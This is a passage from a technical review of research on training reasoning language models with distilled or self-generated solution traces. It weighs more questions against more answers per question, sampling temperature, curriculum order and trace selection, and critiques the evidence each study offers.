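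Deng and colleagues did not compare TrajFusion with examples of equal length that contained several correct traces, so its benefit might come from the errors, the extra text or the habit of trying again. Some of the reported gains on contest problems are also fragile. In one AIME 2024 comparison, single-attempt accuracy rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, a difference of two problems out of thirty, while the average over 16 attempts was 15.6% for both methods.

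### Repeated self-training and the loss of variety

RFT generates solutions and trains on them only once, and it keeps the human solutions in the training set. This matters because a finite sample tends to miss rare paths, which can disappear for good if each round trains on the previous round's output. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, cites work showing that adding generated data to real data limits the damage, whereas replacing the real data does not.

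Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, repeated the loop for several rounds, training each new model on the previous one's correct traces. Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy rose from 61.8% to a peak of 68.9%, but its sampled solutions became less varied in wording and embeddings, and a smaller share of their equations were unique.

The share of unique equations tends to fall as a set of traces grows, so better accuracy alone could lower it among correct traces. But variety also fell among wrong traces, even though there are fewer of them as accuracy rises. Wu, Li and Liu also tested the first model on questions that it had missed and later models had solved. With 64 attempts, it solved almost all of them at least once. Repeated training had mostly made the model better at producing answers it could already reach.

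A model that trains on answers it has judged itself can lose the ability to solve some questions, as well as losing distinct paths. In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Qwen-1.5 models judged their own GSM8K answers and trained on those they accepted. Over successive rounds, Pass@K rose for small K and fell for large K, so the models were losing questions they had solved only rarely. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may not have recognised rare correct answers. A filter that uses known answers, as in RFT and the Mistral experiment, would accept such answers whenever the model sampled them.

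*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) addresses training when the correct answers are unknown and the majority answer serves as the label. The method gives extra credit to unusual traces among those that reached the majority answer.

In on-policy self-distillation, a newer method, the student writes a trace and a second copy of the model, given extra information such as a correct solution, scores it token by token. The student learns to match the second copy's probabilities. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies the version in which the extra information is one of the student's own correct traces, and derives how training changes the odds between two correct paths.

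Suppose that a common path is six times as likely as a rare one, as in the earlier invented question. Reinforcement learning that rewards both equally leaves the ideal odds at 6 to 1, as does a correctness filter. In self-distillation, the example shown to the second copy follows the common path six times out of seven. If seeing an example triples the odds of its path, the expected change in log-odds is (6/7 − 1/7) × ln 3, or about 0.78. The odds rise to about 13 to 1, and a second round takes them to about 34 to 1. RFT's removal of duplicates lowers the odds instead, because it gives both paths equal weight.

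The experimental results on science questions fit this prediction. The table gives averages over four subjects, and the last two rows for each model differ in how many correct traces guided training.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, one example | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, three examples | 73.4 | 78.5 |
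| Olmo-3-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation, one example | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation, three examples | 68.7 | 75.3 |

Self-distilled models did better on a single attempt but gained less from extra attempts. The table compares two kinds of training and leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much variety each method removed. The questions are also multiple-choice, so inconsistent guessing raises Pass@16. With four options, random guessing would reach 99%.

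Nicolicioiu and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model find routes through a graph and counted the different kinds of route it used. Self-distillation produced the fewest kinds, and the self-distilled model failed on test graphs that required the harder routes. Showing it varied correct examples from other models did not restore the variety.

A model's own traces can also be poor training data for reasons other than a lack of alternative paths. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on two sets of 800 of its own correct traces. The model wrote one set unaided, at about 12,000 tokens per trace, and the other with the solution in its prompt, at about 2,000. Training on the unaided traces changed its MATH500 score only from 92.2% to 90.9%, similar to the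 33B LLaMA, which gained nothing from its own samples. Training on the guided traces cut the score to 65.5%.

Kim and colleagues blame the loss of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which express doubt about a step and may precede a change of approach. In a separate test on 100 problems, the average number of such words per response fell from 182.5 to 8.8 when the model was given the full solution. The guided traces were also six times shorter, so the fine-tuning comparison alone can't separate the effect of losing these words from the effect of shorter traces.

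## AceReason-Nemotron 1.1: more questions or more answers per question

Yuan and colleagues compared adding new questions with adding more samples per question, but they had only a few thousand GSM8K questions. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia made the same comparison in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* with up to 383,000 questions and 2.2 million traces.

### Seven datasets and one student

The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model whose traces often run to thousands of tokens. The student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers gathered mathematics and programming questions from seven public collections, removed duplicates, and dropped any question that shared nine consecutive words with a benchmark question. Many of the remaining questions were easy, with answers of about 2,000 tokens or fewer, so the researchers discarded some of these at random. That left 247,000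 mathematics questions and 136,000 programming questions.

AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 used this pool to build seven training sets, v1 to v7, with similar mixes of trace lengths, and trained the student on each until its accuracy levelled off.

| Datasets | What grew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| v1 to v4 | Questions only, with one answer each, starting from 36,000 | 16,000 more mathematics questions (v3 to v4) added 4 points on AIME 2024 and 2 on AIME 2025 |
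| v5 | Questions and answers per question | Matched DeepSeek's own distilled 7B model in mathematics and beat it in programming |
| v6 to v7 | Answers per question, which nearly doubled | AIME 2025 rose from 41.3% to 49.3% |

In v7, mathematics questions had an average of about 4.9 answers each and programming questions about 7.4. The change from v6 to v7 is the clearest evidence that extra answers help, because the questions hardly changed. The paper also reports the v7 student's AIME 2025 score as 48.4%, so the gain is seven or eight points. Each score averages 64 attempts per problem, which keeps sampling noise small.

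New questions seem to improve the student far more per added trace. Going from v3 to v4 gained 2 points with 16,000 extra mathematics traces, while going from v6 to v7 gained 7 or 8 points with about a million extra traces of both kinds. But a student usually gains more from early data than from late data, whatever the data contain, so this comparison exaggerates the advantage of new questions.

### Separating the two effects

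Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effects by fitting an equation to the seven results:

$$z = a\log_2 x + b\log_2 y + c$$

Here x is the number of questions, y is the average number of answers per question, and z is the student's average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two editions of LiveCodeBench. The equation uses logarithms because accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time the data double. Before fitting, the researchers rescaled both logarithms to the same mean and spread. They obtained a = 4.8 for questions and b = 2.6 for answers, and the equation explained 98.9% of the variation in accuracy. They concluded that new questions may have the larger effect.

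The close fit is limited evidence for the equation, which has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only seven datasets. Four of those datasets had one answer per question, so the estimated effect of adding answers depends on the other three. The datasets also grew by adding questions first and answers later. If each doubling of the data raises accuracy less than the one before, the equation will overstate the effect of questions because they were added first.

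Rescaling also affects the comparison. Across the seven datasets, the number of questions grew more than tenfold and the number of answers per question less than sixfold, so one unit of spread probably covers more doublings for questions than for answers. The gap per doubling is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 4.8 and 2.6.

Because log₂ x + log₂ y is the logarithm of the total number of traces, equal gains from doubling the questions and doubling the answers per question would mean that only the total matters. In that case, 100,000 questions with one answer each would train a student as well as 25,000 with four. A new question is more useful than another answer only to the extent that the two gains differ. Testing this directly requires datasets of the same total size with different splits between questions and answers, and none of the seven datasets were built that way.

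### What a second answer adds

A new question can introduce a topic, theorem or kind of pitfall that no earlier question required. A second answer to an old question adds none of these, but it helps the student learn which parts of the first answer were necessary. For example, one trace might solve a counting problem by listing cases and another by using a recurrence. A student trained only on the first can lower its loss by memorising the list. Training on both also teaches it that either method works.

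Under the variance formula from the first section, B/Q + W/(QN), each extra answer per question helps less than the one before. If questions differ from one another as much as answers to the same question do (B = W), doubling the questions always halves the variance, while doubling the answers cuts it by a quarter when each question has one answer and by only 6% when each has eight. Later answers are also less likely to contain a new path, as the counts of distinct equation lists showed.

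Additional answers to a question still help the student after repeated passes over the existing answers stop helping. On both v6 and v7, accuracy improved up to the fifth pass over the data and levelled off between the fifth and sixth. The student trained on v7, which has nearly the same questions as v6 but almost twice as many answers, did better throughout.

Liu and colleagues suggest that repeated passes help because of exposure bias. During training, the student continues the teacher's text, but when it generates answers, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Fitting the teacher's traces more closely may reduce mistakes early in a long answer, where they do the most damage.

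The Nvidia team also notes that new, varied questions become hard to find beyond a certain number, while more answers require only computation. Earlier projects had already relied heavily on extra answers, but extra sampling mostly adds answers to questions that already have some. *OpenMathInstruct-1* (2024) sampled 128 solutions for each GSM8K training problem and 224 for each MATH problem. At least one solution was correct for 99.1% of the GSM8K problems, but for only 80.1% of the MATH problems. If a teacher solved a problem 1.3% of the time, it would have a 95% chance of getting it right at least once in 224 attempts, so the teacher probably solved most of the remaining MATH problems less often than that.

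The successor, *OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2025), also from Nvidia, contains 14 million question-and-solution pairs from about 600,000 questions, or roughly 23 solutions per question. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on them scored 67.8% on MATH, compared with 51.9% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. The two models differ in far more than the number of solutions per question, so the gain can't be attributed to either more questions or more solutions per question.

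### The same budget, split differently

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the same month as the Nvidia paper, ran the missing test. It kept the total number of traces fixed and varied the number of answers per question. Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 DeepSeek-R1 traces, with one, four or sixteen answers per question. The paper also varied how strictly it removed duplicate questions. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks after training on science questions.

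| Answers per question | Questions | Duplicates kept | Exact duplicates removed | Near-duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| 4 | 7,900 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 34.9 |
| 16 | 1,975 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 36.1 |

Training on sixteen answers to each of about 2,000 questions worked at least as well as training on one answer to each of 31,600. For mathematics, four answers per question gave the best results and sixteen the second best. For programming, the combinations gave similar results. The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5 points. The team chose sixteen answers per question for its final dataset because this produced a much larger dataset from the same questions.

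These results make a large advantage for new questions over additional answers unlikely. If doubling the questions added four points and doubling the answers added three, for example, the students with sixteen answers per question would have scored four points lower than those with one, but they scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher.

New questions can also be worse than old ones. When Guha and colleagues drew 31,600 programming questions from the two best sources, the student averaged 41.3%, compared with 36.4% when they drew the same number from sixteen sources. Liu and colleagues took their questions from collections they had judged to be high quality and balanced the difficulty, so their new questions were probably about as good as the old ones.

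*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* also found small differences with a fixed budget of about 64,000 sampled traces. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) found small differences with only 50 traces. Its 32-billion-parameter student scored 21.2% on 256 contest problems after training on ten questions with five solutions each, 20.9% with 25 questions and two solutions each, and 19.3% with 50 questions and one solution each. When the student gave the most common of 64 answers, the three scores were within half a point of one another.

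Ho, Schmid and Yun found a large advantage for new questions in 2022, but their students were learning arithmetic from at most 420 short questions. The advantage seems to shrink when the student already knows the material and a few thousand good questions are available.

The finished models from the two 2025 projects support the same conclusion, but they differ in too many respects to settle the matter. The final OpenThoughts dataset had 1.2 million traces, or sixteen answers for each of about 75,000 questions, and the student trained on it scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025. Liu and colleagues' student had five times as many questions and nearly twice as many traces, and scored 62.0% and 48.4%. However, the OpenThoughts student had a different starting model and a different teacher, Alibaba's QwQ-32B. In a separate test by Guha and colleagues, replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B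 as the mathematics teacher raised the student's average on mathematics benchmarks from 64.8% to 71.6%.

The same project found little benefit from checking answers. On mathematics questions, a student trained on a random half of the traces did at least as well as one trained on the half that a GPT model had verified (41.6% against 40.0%). If that holds elsewhere, having questions with known answers matters less than having good questions.

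### A thousand traces or half a million

Some researchers doubt that large datasets are needed. In their literature survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than the amount. They cite studies in which fewer than 1,000 traces, and in one case only ten, brought out reasoning in a model. They also warn that many findings in this field are correlations that other variables could explain.

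Li, Emad and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested the claim in *NaturalThoughts* by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1 traces for randomly chosen questions. The table compares the results with those from training on LIMO, a set of 817 examples that another team selected by hand. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training traces | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
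| None | 29.0 | 49.1 |
| 817, hand-picked (LIMO) | 34.0 | 56.5 |
| 1,000, random | 37.1 | 57.8 |
| 10,000, random | 37.6 | 61.3 |
| 100,000, random | 42.5 | 67.5 |
| 500,000, random | 48.3 | 72.3 |

The first thousand traces added 8.1 points on GPQA Diamond and 8.7 on MATH-500, and the next 499,000 added 11.2 and 14.5. Both sides are therefore partly right. A small set raises scores quickly, probably by prompting the student to use skills it already has, and a large set keeps raising them but takes many more traces per point.

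The size of the student matters too. Du and colleagues found that 20 traces were enough to make a 32-billion-parameter model reason at length and outscore a much larger model without such training, but the same training failed on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In the Meta experiments, increasing the number of traces from 1,000 to 100,000 added 9.7 points on MATH-500 for an 8-billion-parameter student and 2.2 for a 70-billion-parameter student, although the larger student was already at 86.3% and had less room to improve. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student, so it is unsurprising that it was still improving at 2.2 million traces.

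The Meta team also tried choosing questions and traces for variety. Sampling 10,000 questions evenly across topics lowered the GPQA Diamond score from 37.6% to 32.7%. Favouring traces that used a moderately large number of reasoning strategies, such as checking a step or backtracking, raised it to 38.8%. With 500,000 traces, this selection added 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 3.1 on MATH-500. The researchers conclude that variety in reasoning matters more than variety in questions. However, their measure counts strategies within a single trace, so a question would score well even if all its traces used the same six strategies in the same order.

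### Questions the student cannot yet solve

Extra answers are most useful for questions that are still too hard for the student. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) studied this in *CoScale-RL* as preparation for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right. They estimate that a question the model solves 0.1% of the time would need at least 10,000 attempts per training step to give a stable signal.

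One experiment used 90 problems in combinatorics and probability, with ten correct solutions to each from QwQ-32B. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was fine-tuned seven times, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 or 10 solutions per problem. A problem counted as solvable if the student got it right at least once in 16 attempts. The number of training solutions needed to make a problem solvable varied widely, with a long tail of problems that needed several.

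Chance could produce part of that tail. Suppose a student solves a problem 2% of the time, however many solutions it has seen. It then has a 28% chance of passing the test after any one training run and a 90% chance of passing at least once in seven runs. The student would first pass on many such problems at four or five solutions, so those problems would seem to have needed that many.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained one student on 20 solutions to each of the 90 problems and another on one solution to each of 1,800 problems. The first solved its training problems in 11.5% of attempts and the second in 3.8%. After twelve passes through the data, however, the first student had trained on each problem 240 times and the second twelve times. More solutions per problem clearly help a student learn those problems, but these scores can't show whether they help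 with new ones.

The main experiment did test new questions, using a student model with 0.5 billion parameters. One version trained on about 30,000 solutions to 4,700 problems, and another on 32,000 problems with one solution each. The table shows the percentage of attempts that were correct on four sets of unseen problems.

| Test set (problems) | Before training | One solution each | Several solutions each | One each, then standard reinforcement learning | Full CoScale-RL |
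|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (54) | 24.7 | 17.9 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 40.7 |
| OpenMathReasoning (200) | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| AMC12 (19) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| OlymMATH (29) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Fine-tuning alone produced no clear winner, and both students did worse than the untrained model on MATH-500. The difference appeared after reinforcement learning. Before training on extra solutions, the student could solve only 273 of the 4,710 problems at least 5% of the time, the threshold for including a problem in that stage. Adding two solutions for each unsolved problem made another 195 usable, and adding eight each made 1,291 usable. Rounds of reinforcement learning in between also helped. The full method also gave harder problems more attempts per step, so the results in the last column can't be attributed to extra solutions alone.

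One example is the problem of counting the ways to join the 24 corners of a regular polygon in pairs with 12 segments of equal length. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got it wrong in all 8,192 attempts. After fine-tuning on 50 correct solutions, it succeeded in 7 of 512 attempts, and 50 steps of reinforcement learning on this single problem raised its success rate to about 80%. The model had learned more than the answer to this problem, since it also sometimes solved versions with 26 to 40 corners before training on them.

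### Temperature during reinforcement learning

When Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the students trained on v5 and v7, the gap between them on AIME 2024 shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6. Extra questions and answers therefore help less if the student will go through reinforcement learning afterwards.

Sampling temperature matters again at this stage because the student now learns from its own traces. The Nvidia researchers compared three temperatures and tracked the temperature-adjusted entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its token choices after temperature scaling. At T = 0.6, entropy started at about 0.15 and stayed below 0.2, so the student rarely tried anything new. At T = 1.0, it started at about 0.4 and fell to 0.22, and the student got fewer answers right early on. At T = 0.85, it rose from 0.26 to 0.38, and this student scored highest on AIME 2024,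 with 67.6% against 64.6% for T = 0.6 and 65.3% for T = 1.0. On AIME 2025, 0.85 and 1.0 were nearly tied (56.8% and 56.7%). The team's rule of thumb is to choose a temperature that keeps this entropy near 0.3. An entropy target should carry over to other models better than a fixed temperature, since the same temperature spreads the choices of a confident model much less than those of an uncertain one. For answering questions rather than training, 0.6 gave slightly better results on average.

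## DASD: low-temperature traces first, then high-temperature ones

The Nvidia team compared sampling temperatures only for the stage where the student learns from its own traces. In January 2026, Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud varied the teacher's temperature while building a small reasoning model with a method they call Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation (DASD). They sampled traces at T = 0.6 and T = 1.0, compared students trained on each set, and then trained one student on both sets, with the low-temperature traces first.

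### What T = 1.0 does to the traces and the loss

The main teacher was gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. The student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 4 billion parameters and solved 47.4% of AIME 2025 problems before distillation.

The researchers drew 50,000 mathematics traces at each temperature and gave every trace one score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

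$$s=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)^{1/n}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

A three-token trace with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.71, and so does a six-token trace that repeats those probabilities. At T = 0.6, the scores fell in a narrow, high range. At T = 1.0, they spread over a much wider one, which the team took as a sign that the traces covered more of the teacher's possible answers.

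A change of method barely affects this score. If a single token decides the method in a 10,000-token trace, choosing a method with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9 lowers the score by about 0.02%. Nearly all the spread must come from thousands of smaller choices, many of them about wording. The plot also pools traces for different questions, so it can't show how much the answers to any one question differ.

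When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the student, the loss fell quickly on the T = 0.6 traces and stayed higher on the T = 1.0 traces. They attribute this to the rare and possibly noisy traces that a high temperature produces, which a small student struggles to learn. But part of the gap exists because more varied data have a higher minimum loss for any student.

### The schedule against an equal amount of data

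The table shows the percentage of AIME problems that students answered correctly.

| Training traces | Total | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.6 | 50,000 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| T = 1.0 | 50,000 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| T = 1.0 | 100,000 | 83.1 | 78.9 |
| T = 0.6, then T = 1.0 | 50,000 + 50,000 | 85.2 | 81.3 |

The T = 1.0 traces produced the better student despite the higher loss. Yan and colleagues argue that this is because of wider coverage, which may be right, but there are other possible explanations, such as repetition. They noticed that gpt-oss-120b repeats whole sentences and paragraphs more often at low temperatures, and that a student trained on such text can fall into endless loops. They filtered repetition out of their final dataset, but any repetition the filter missed would hurt the T = 0.6 student more.

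The last two rows are the fair comparison, because both students trained on 100,000 traces. The schedule scored 2.1 points higher than T = 1.0 alone on AIME 2024 and 2.4 points higher on AIME 2025. Its lead on AIME 2025 over the student trained on 50,000 traces at T = 1.0 is 5.2 points, but 2.8 of those came from doubling the T = 1.0 data.

Both gains amount to less than one AIME problem. Yan and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at each problem, so differences smaller than one problem are meaningful. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) shows why the averaging was necessary. It tested nine models with 20 random seeds each, and their single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. With 1,920 attempts per contest, the random error in each of Yan's scores is at most about 0.9 points. But a gain of 2.1 points could come from one problem whose success rate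 rose from 20% to 83%, and a different set of 30 problems might show no gain.

More attempts don't remove the variation between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports that three students trained the same way with different random seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. That spread was about fifty times the noise from resampling a single student's answers. Those runs were unusually unstable, and Yan's were probably much steadier. But the Alibaba team gives one score per setting and no repeated runs, so we can't tell whether a two-point gap is larger than the normal difference between two runs of the same recipe.

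### Another teacher, and three subjects at once

The team repeated the experiment with a teacher from the student's own family, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, and half as many traces.

| Training traces | Total | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.6 | 25,000 | 79.0 | 71.3 |
| T = 1.0 | 25,000 | 82.9 | 70.2 |
| T = 0.6, then T = 1.0 | 25,000 + 25,000 | 83.1 | 73.1 |

Here the higher temperature raised the score by 3.9 points on one contest and lowered it by 1.1 on the other. One would expect a weaker effect than with gpt-oss-120b, since raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 changed this teacher's trace probabilities much less.

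The schedule beat T = 1.0 alone by 0.2 and 2.9 points, but it used twice as much data. With the other teacher, doubling the T = 1.0 data had added 0.0 and 2.8 points, so the extra traces could account for all of the gain. Yan and colleagues conclude that the two temperatures complement each other, but they report no student trained on 50,000 traces from this teacher at a single temperature.

A third experiment, again with gpt-oss-120b, mixed mathematics, code and science in a 5:2:2 ratio. This one does include an equal-data comparison.

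| Training traces | Total | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.6 | 45,000 | 74.6 | 44.1 | 65.5 |
| T = 1.0 | 45,000 | 75.2 | 47.3 | 65.4 |
| T = 1.0 | 90,000 | 75.8 | 51.3 | 65.4 |
| T = 0.6, then T = 1.0 | 45,000 + 45,000 | 77.5 | 51.0 | 66.4 |

With the same amount of data, the schedule gained 1.7 points in mathematics and 1.0 in science (two of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions), but lost 0.3 in programming. The team suggests that the mixture contained too little code for the schedule to help there. Using T = 1.0 data, and more of it, did improve programming.

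These scores also give a rough idea of how much unexplained variation there is. At T = 0.6, the student trained on 25,000 mathematics traces and 20,000 others scored 74.6% on AIME 2025, while the student in the first experiment, trained on 50,000 mathematics traces, scored 71.9%. At T = 1.0 the order reversed, with 75.2% for the mixture and 76.1% for mathematics alone. Code and science traces may help with contest problems, but it is odd that they would help only at the lower temperature. This swing is as large as the schedule's gains, even though the comparison doesn't involve schedules.

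### Does the order matter?

Yan and colleagues compare their schedule to a curriculum that runs from easy to hard. Low-temperature traces resemble one another, so the student learns their patterns quickly and its early updates are stable. After learning these patterns, it can learn the rarer solutions in the high-temperature traces, which would have slowed it down at the start. Yan and colleagues also describe the schedule as the reverse of annealing, which starts at a high temperature and cools down.

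The experiments don't test the effect of the order. That would require a student trained on the same 100,000 traces in shuffled order, and ideally another trained on the T = 1.0 traces first, but the paper includes neither. The schedule's lead might therefore come from training on both kinds of trace, regardless of order.

Two other features of the design could produce the lead. The first is the learning rate. In the final training recipe, each stage starts at 5e-5 and falls to 1e-5 over six passes through the data. If the smaller experiments worked the same way, the student trained on the schedule had a second period of large updates that the other student lacked. The second is the test temperature. The team sampled every student at T = 1.0, and at that setting a student trained on T = 0.6 traces writes roughly as the teacher does at T = 0.6. A student that saw such traces before the T =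 1.0 ones may keep somewhat sharper probabilities and make fewer mistakes. If so, sampling the student trained only on T = 1.0 traces at 0.8 or 0.9 might close the gap without a schedule.

Other work on the order of training examples is inconclusive. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 mathematics examples and changed only the order. One of their measures of difficulty was perplexity, the reciprocal of the geometric mean above, computed on each model's own answers to a question. Starting with the low-perplexity questions beat the reverse order in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It also beat a random shuffle in 10, by an average of 1.4 points. Each benchmark had 512 questions, so each score has a standard error of about two points. Mistral-7B, however, did better with the high-perplexity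 questions first on four of the five benchmarks.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found that easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage over random order at a fixed training budget, for either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, though it tested synthetic logic puzzles, not mathematics. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report the result furthest from Yan's account in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model on 338,000 traces, sorted by perplexity under that model before training. The student that saw the highest-perplexity traces first in each pass scored 55.8% on a benchmark of olympiad problems, against 39.5% for random order and 24.3% for lowest-perplexity first.

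That gap is far too large to be chance, and it points the opposite way. The two designs differ in more than order, though. Li et al. sorted by the student's own perplexity and repeated the order in all four passes, so every pass ended on familiar text. They were also retraining a model that already reasoned well, and they explain the benefit as adapting to a new style early, then recovering old abilities on easier examples. Yan's student had much less reasoning ability to preserve, and its T = 1.0 traces were only moderately harder to predict than its T = 0.6 ones. The shuffled control is still worth running before copying the low-to-high temperature schedule.

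### Choosing traces by where teacher and student disagree

DASD also uses divergence-aware sampling, which selects among the teacher's traces instead of changing the temperature. It favors traces to which the teacher assigns high probability and the student assigns low probability.

Yan and colleagues start from a weakness of fine-tuning on text. Training raises the student's probability for every token in a trace, even when that probability is already higher than the teacher's. If the teacher gives a token 20% and the student gives it 50%, training on that token moves the student further from the teacher. They call this a misleading gradient. Sentences that are much more probable under the teacher than under the student don't have this problem, because raising the student's probability moves it towards the teacher's.

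The argument is strongest when the student sees few traces. In this example, the teacher picks another token in four traces out of five, and training on each of those lowers the student's 50% probability. Over many samples from the teacher at T = 1.0, the student's probability settles at 20%, which is why sampled text can stand in for the teacher's distribution.

The selection rule comes from an earlier paper by much of the same team, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The method splits each trace into sentences and computes the geometric mean probability of each sentence under the teacher and under the untrained student. A sentence counts as a "teacher sentence" if the teacher's value exceeds the student's by more than a threshold, usually 0.1 to 0.2. For each question, the method keeps the trace with the most teacher sentences. The researchers chose this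 rule after finding that teacher sentences were more common in finished students' correct answers to test questions than in their wrong ones. This is a correlation, which they then tested in training experiments.

The table gives results from Yan's experiments for training sets of equal size, with AIME 2024 first in each pair and AIME 2025 second.

| Teacher and data | Random choice | Divergence-aware sampling |
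|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 50,000 at T = 0.6 | 81.7 / 71.9 | 83.3 / 74.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 50,000 at T = 1.0 | 83.1 / 76.1 | 85.0 / 79.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, 25,000 at T = 0.6 | 79.0 / 71.3 | 82.5 / 71.9 |

On the three-subject mixture at T = 0.6, selection added 1.0 point on AIME 2025, 3.2 on LiveCodeBench and 0.2 on GPQA Diamond. These gains are about as small as those of the schedule but more consistent. Liu and his co-authors ran five more pairs, and across the two papers the student trained on selected traces had the higher average in all nine pairs. If selection did nothing, that would happen about once in 500 tries, assuming the teams published every pair they ran. With gpt-oss-120b at T = 1.0, a student trained on 50,000 selected traces did slightly better than one trained on 100,000 random traces, which scored 83.1 and 78.9. So selection can replace some of the training data, although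 the teacher has to generate several traces per question, most of which go unused.

Part of the benefit may come from length, since longer traces tend to have more teacher sentences. Counting teacher sentences favors a trace with 60 out of 300 over one with 40 out of 100, although the second has twice the proportion. In a test with DeepSeek-R1 as teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as student, Liu and his co-authors also tried keeping the longest trace. The average over four mathematics benchmarks was 56.2% for random choice, 57.9% for the longest trace and 58.7% for the one with the most teacher sentences. Choosing by length alone therefore gave about two thirds of the gain, without any probabilities from either model.

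The rule also conflicts with the established idea that a student learns best from traces close to what it would write itself. GRAPE, a selection method by another team, keeps the trace to which the student assigns the highest probability. Liu and his co-authors compared the rule with GRAPE, again averaging over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Teacher → student | Random choice | GRAPE | Most teacher sentences |
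|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 → Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.2 | 55.1 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 → Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.9 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B → Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.0 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b → Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 76.4 |

GRAPE did no better than random choice overall, but other researchers still build on the idea behind it. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) reuse the traces that a teacher generated during its own reinforcement learning. For each question they keep the correct trace to which the teacher assigned the highest likelihood, because students from several model families tended to assign high likelihood to the same trace. Their students train first on questions that the teacher always solved, then on pairs of right and wrong traces for harder questions. On average they matched students trained on freshly generated traces, and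 reusing the traces saved about 76 million tokens of sampling. The method has too many parts for that result to be evidence against divergence-aware sampling. It does suggest that traces near the student's own style are at least good enough, and that the best selection rule may depend on how much the student differs from the teacher.

### The full training run

For the released model, DASD-4B-Thinking, Yan and colleagues used both methods together on a larger dataset of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following questions. They removed traces that were too long, lacked a final answer, or contained tool calls or repetition. None of these filters compares the final answer with a known one, so they seem not to have used the usual correctness filter.

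| Stage | Traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | – | 47.4 | 35.1 | 62.5 |
| T = 0.6 | 105,000 | 84.2 | 74.0 | 50.6 | 67.7 |
| T = 1.0 | 330,000 | 87.7 | 83.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| Mixed-policy | 12,700 | 88.5 | 83.3 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

The T = 1.0 stage raised the programming score by 16.6 points and AIME 2025 by 9.0, but left GPQA Diamond unchanged. It had three times as many traces as the stage before it, so these gains don't show that temperature or order was responsible. The choice of teacher and student mattered far more than the schedule. In the smaller experiments, training on 50,000 ordinary traces at T = 0.6 raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 47.4% to 71.9%, a gain about ten times the 2.4 points that the schedule added with the same amount of data.

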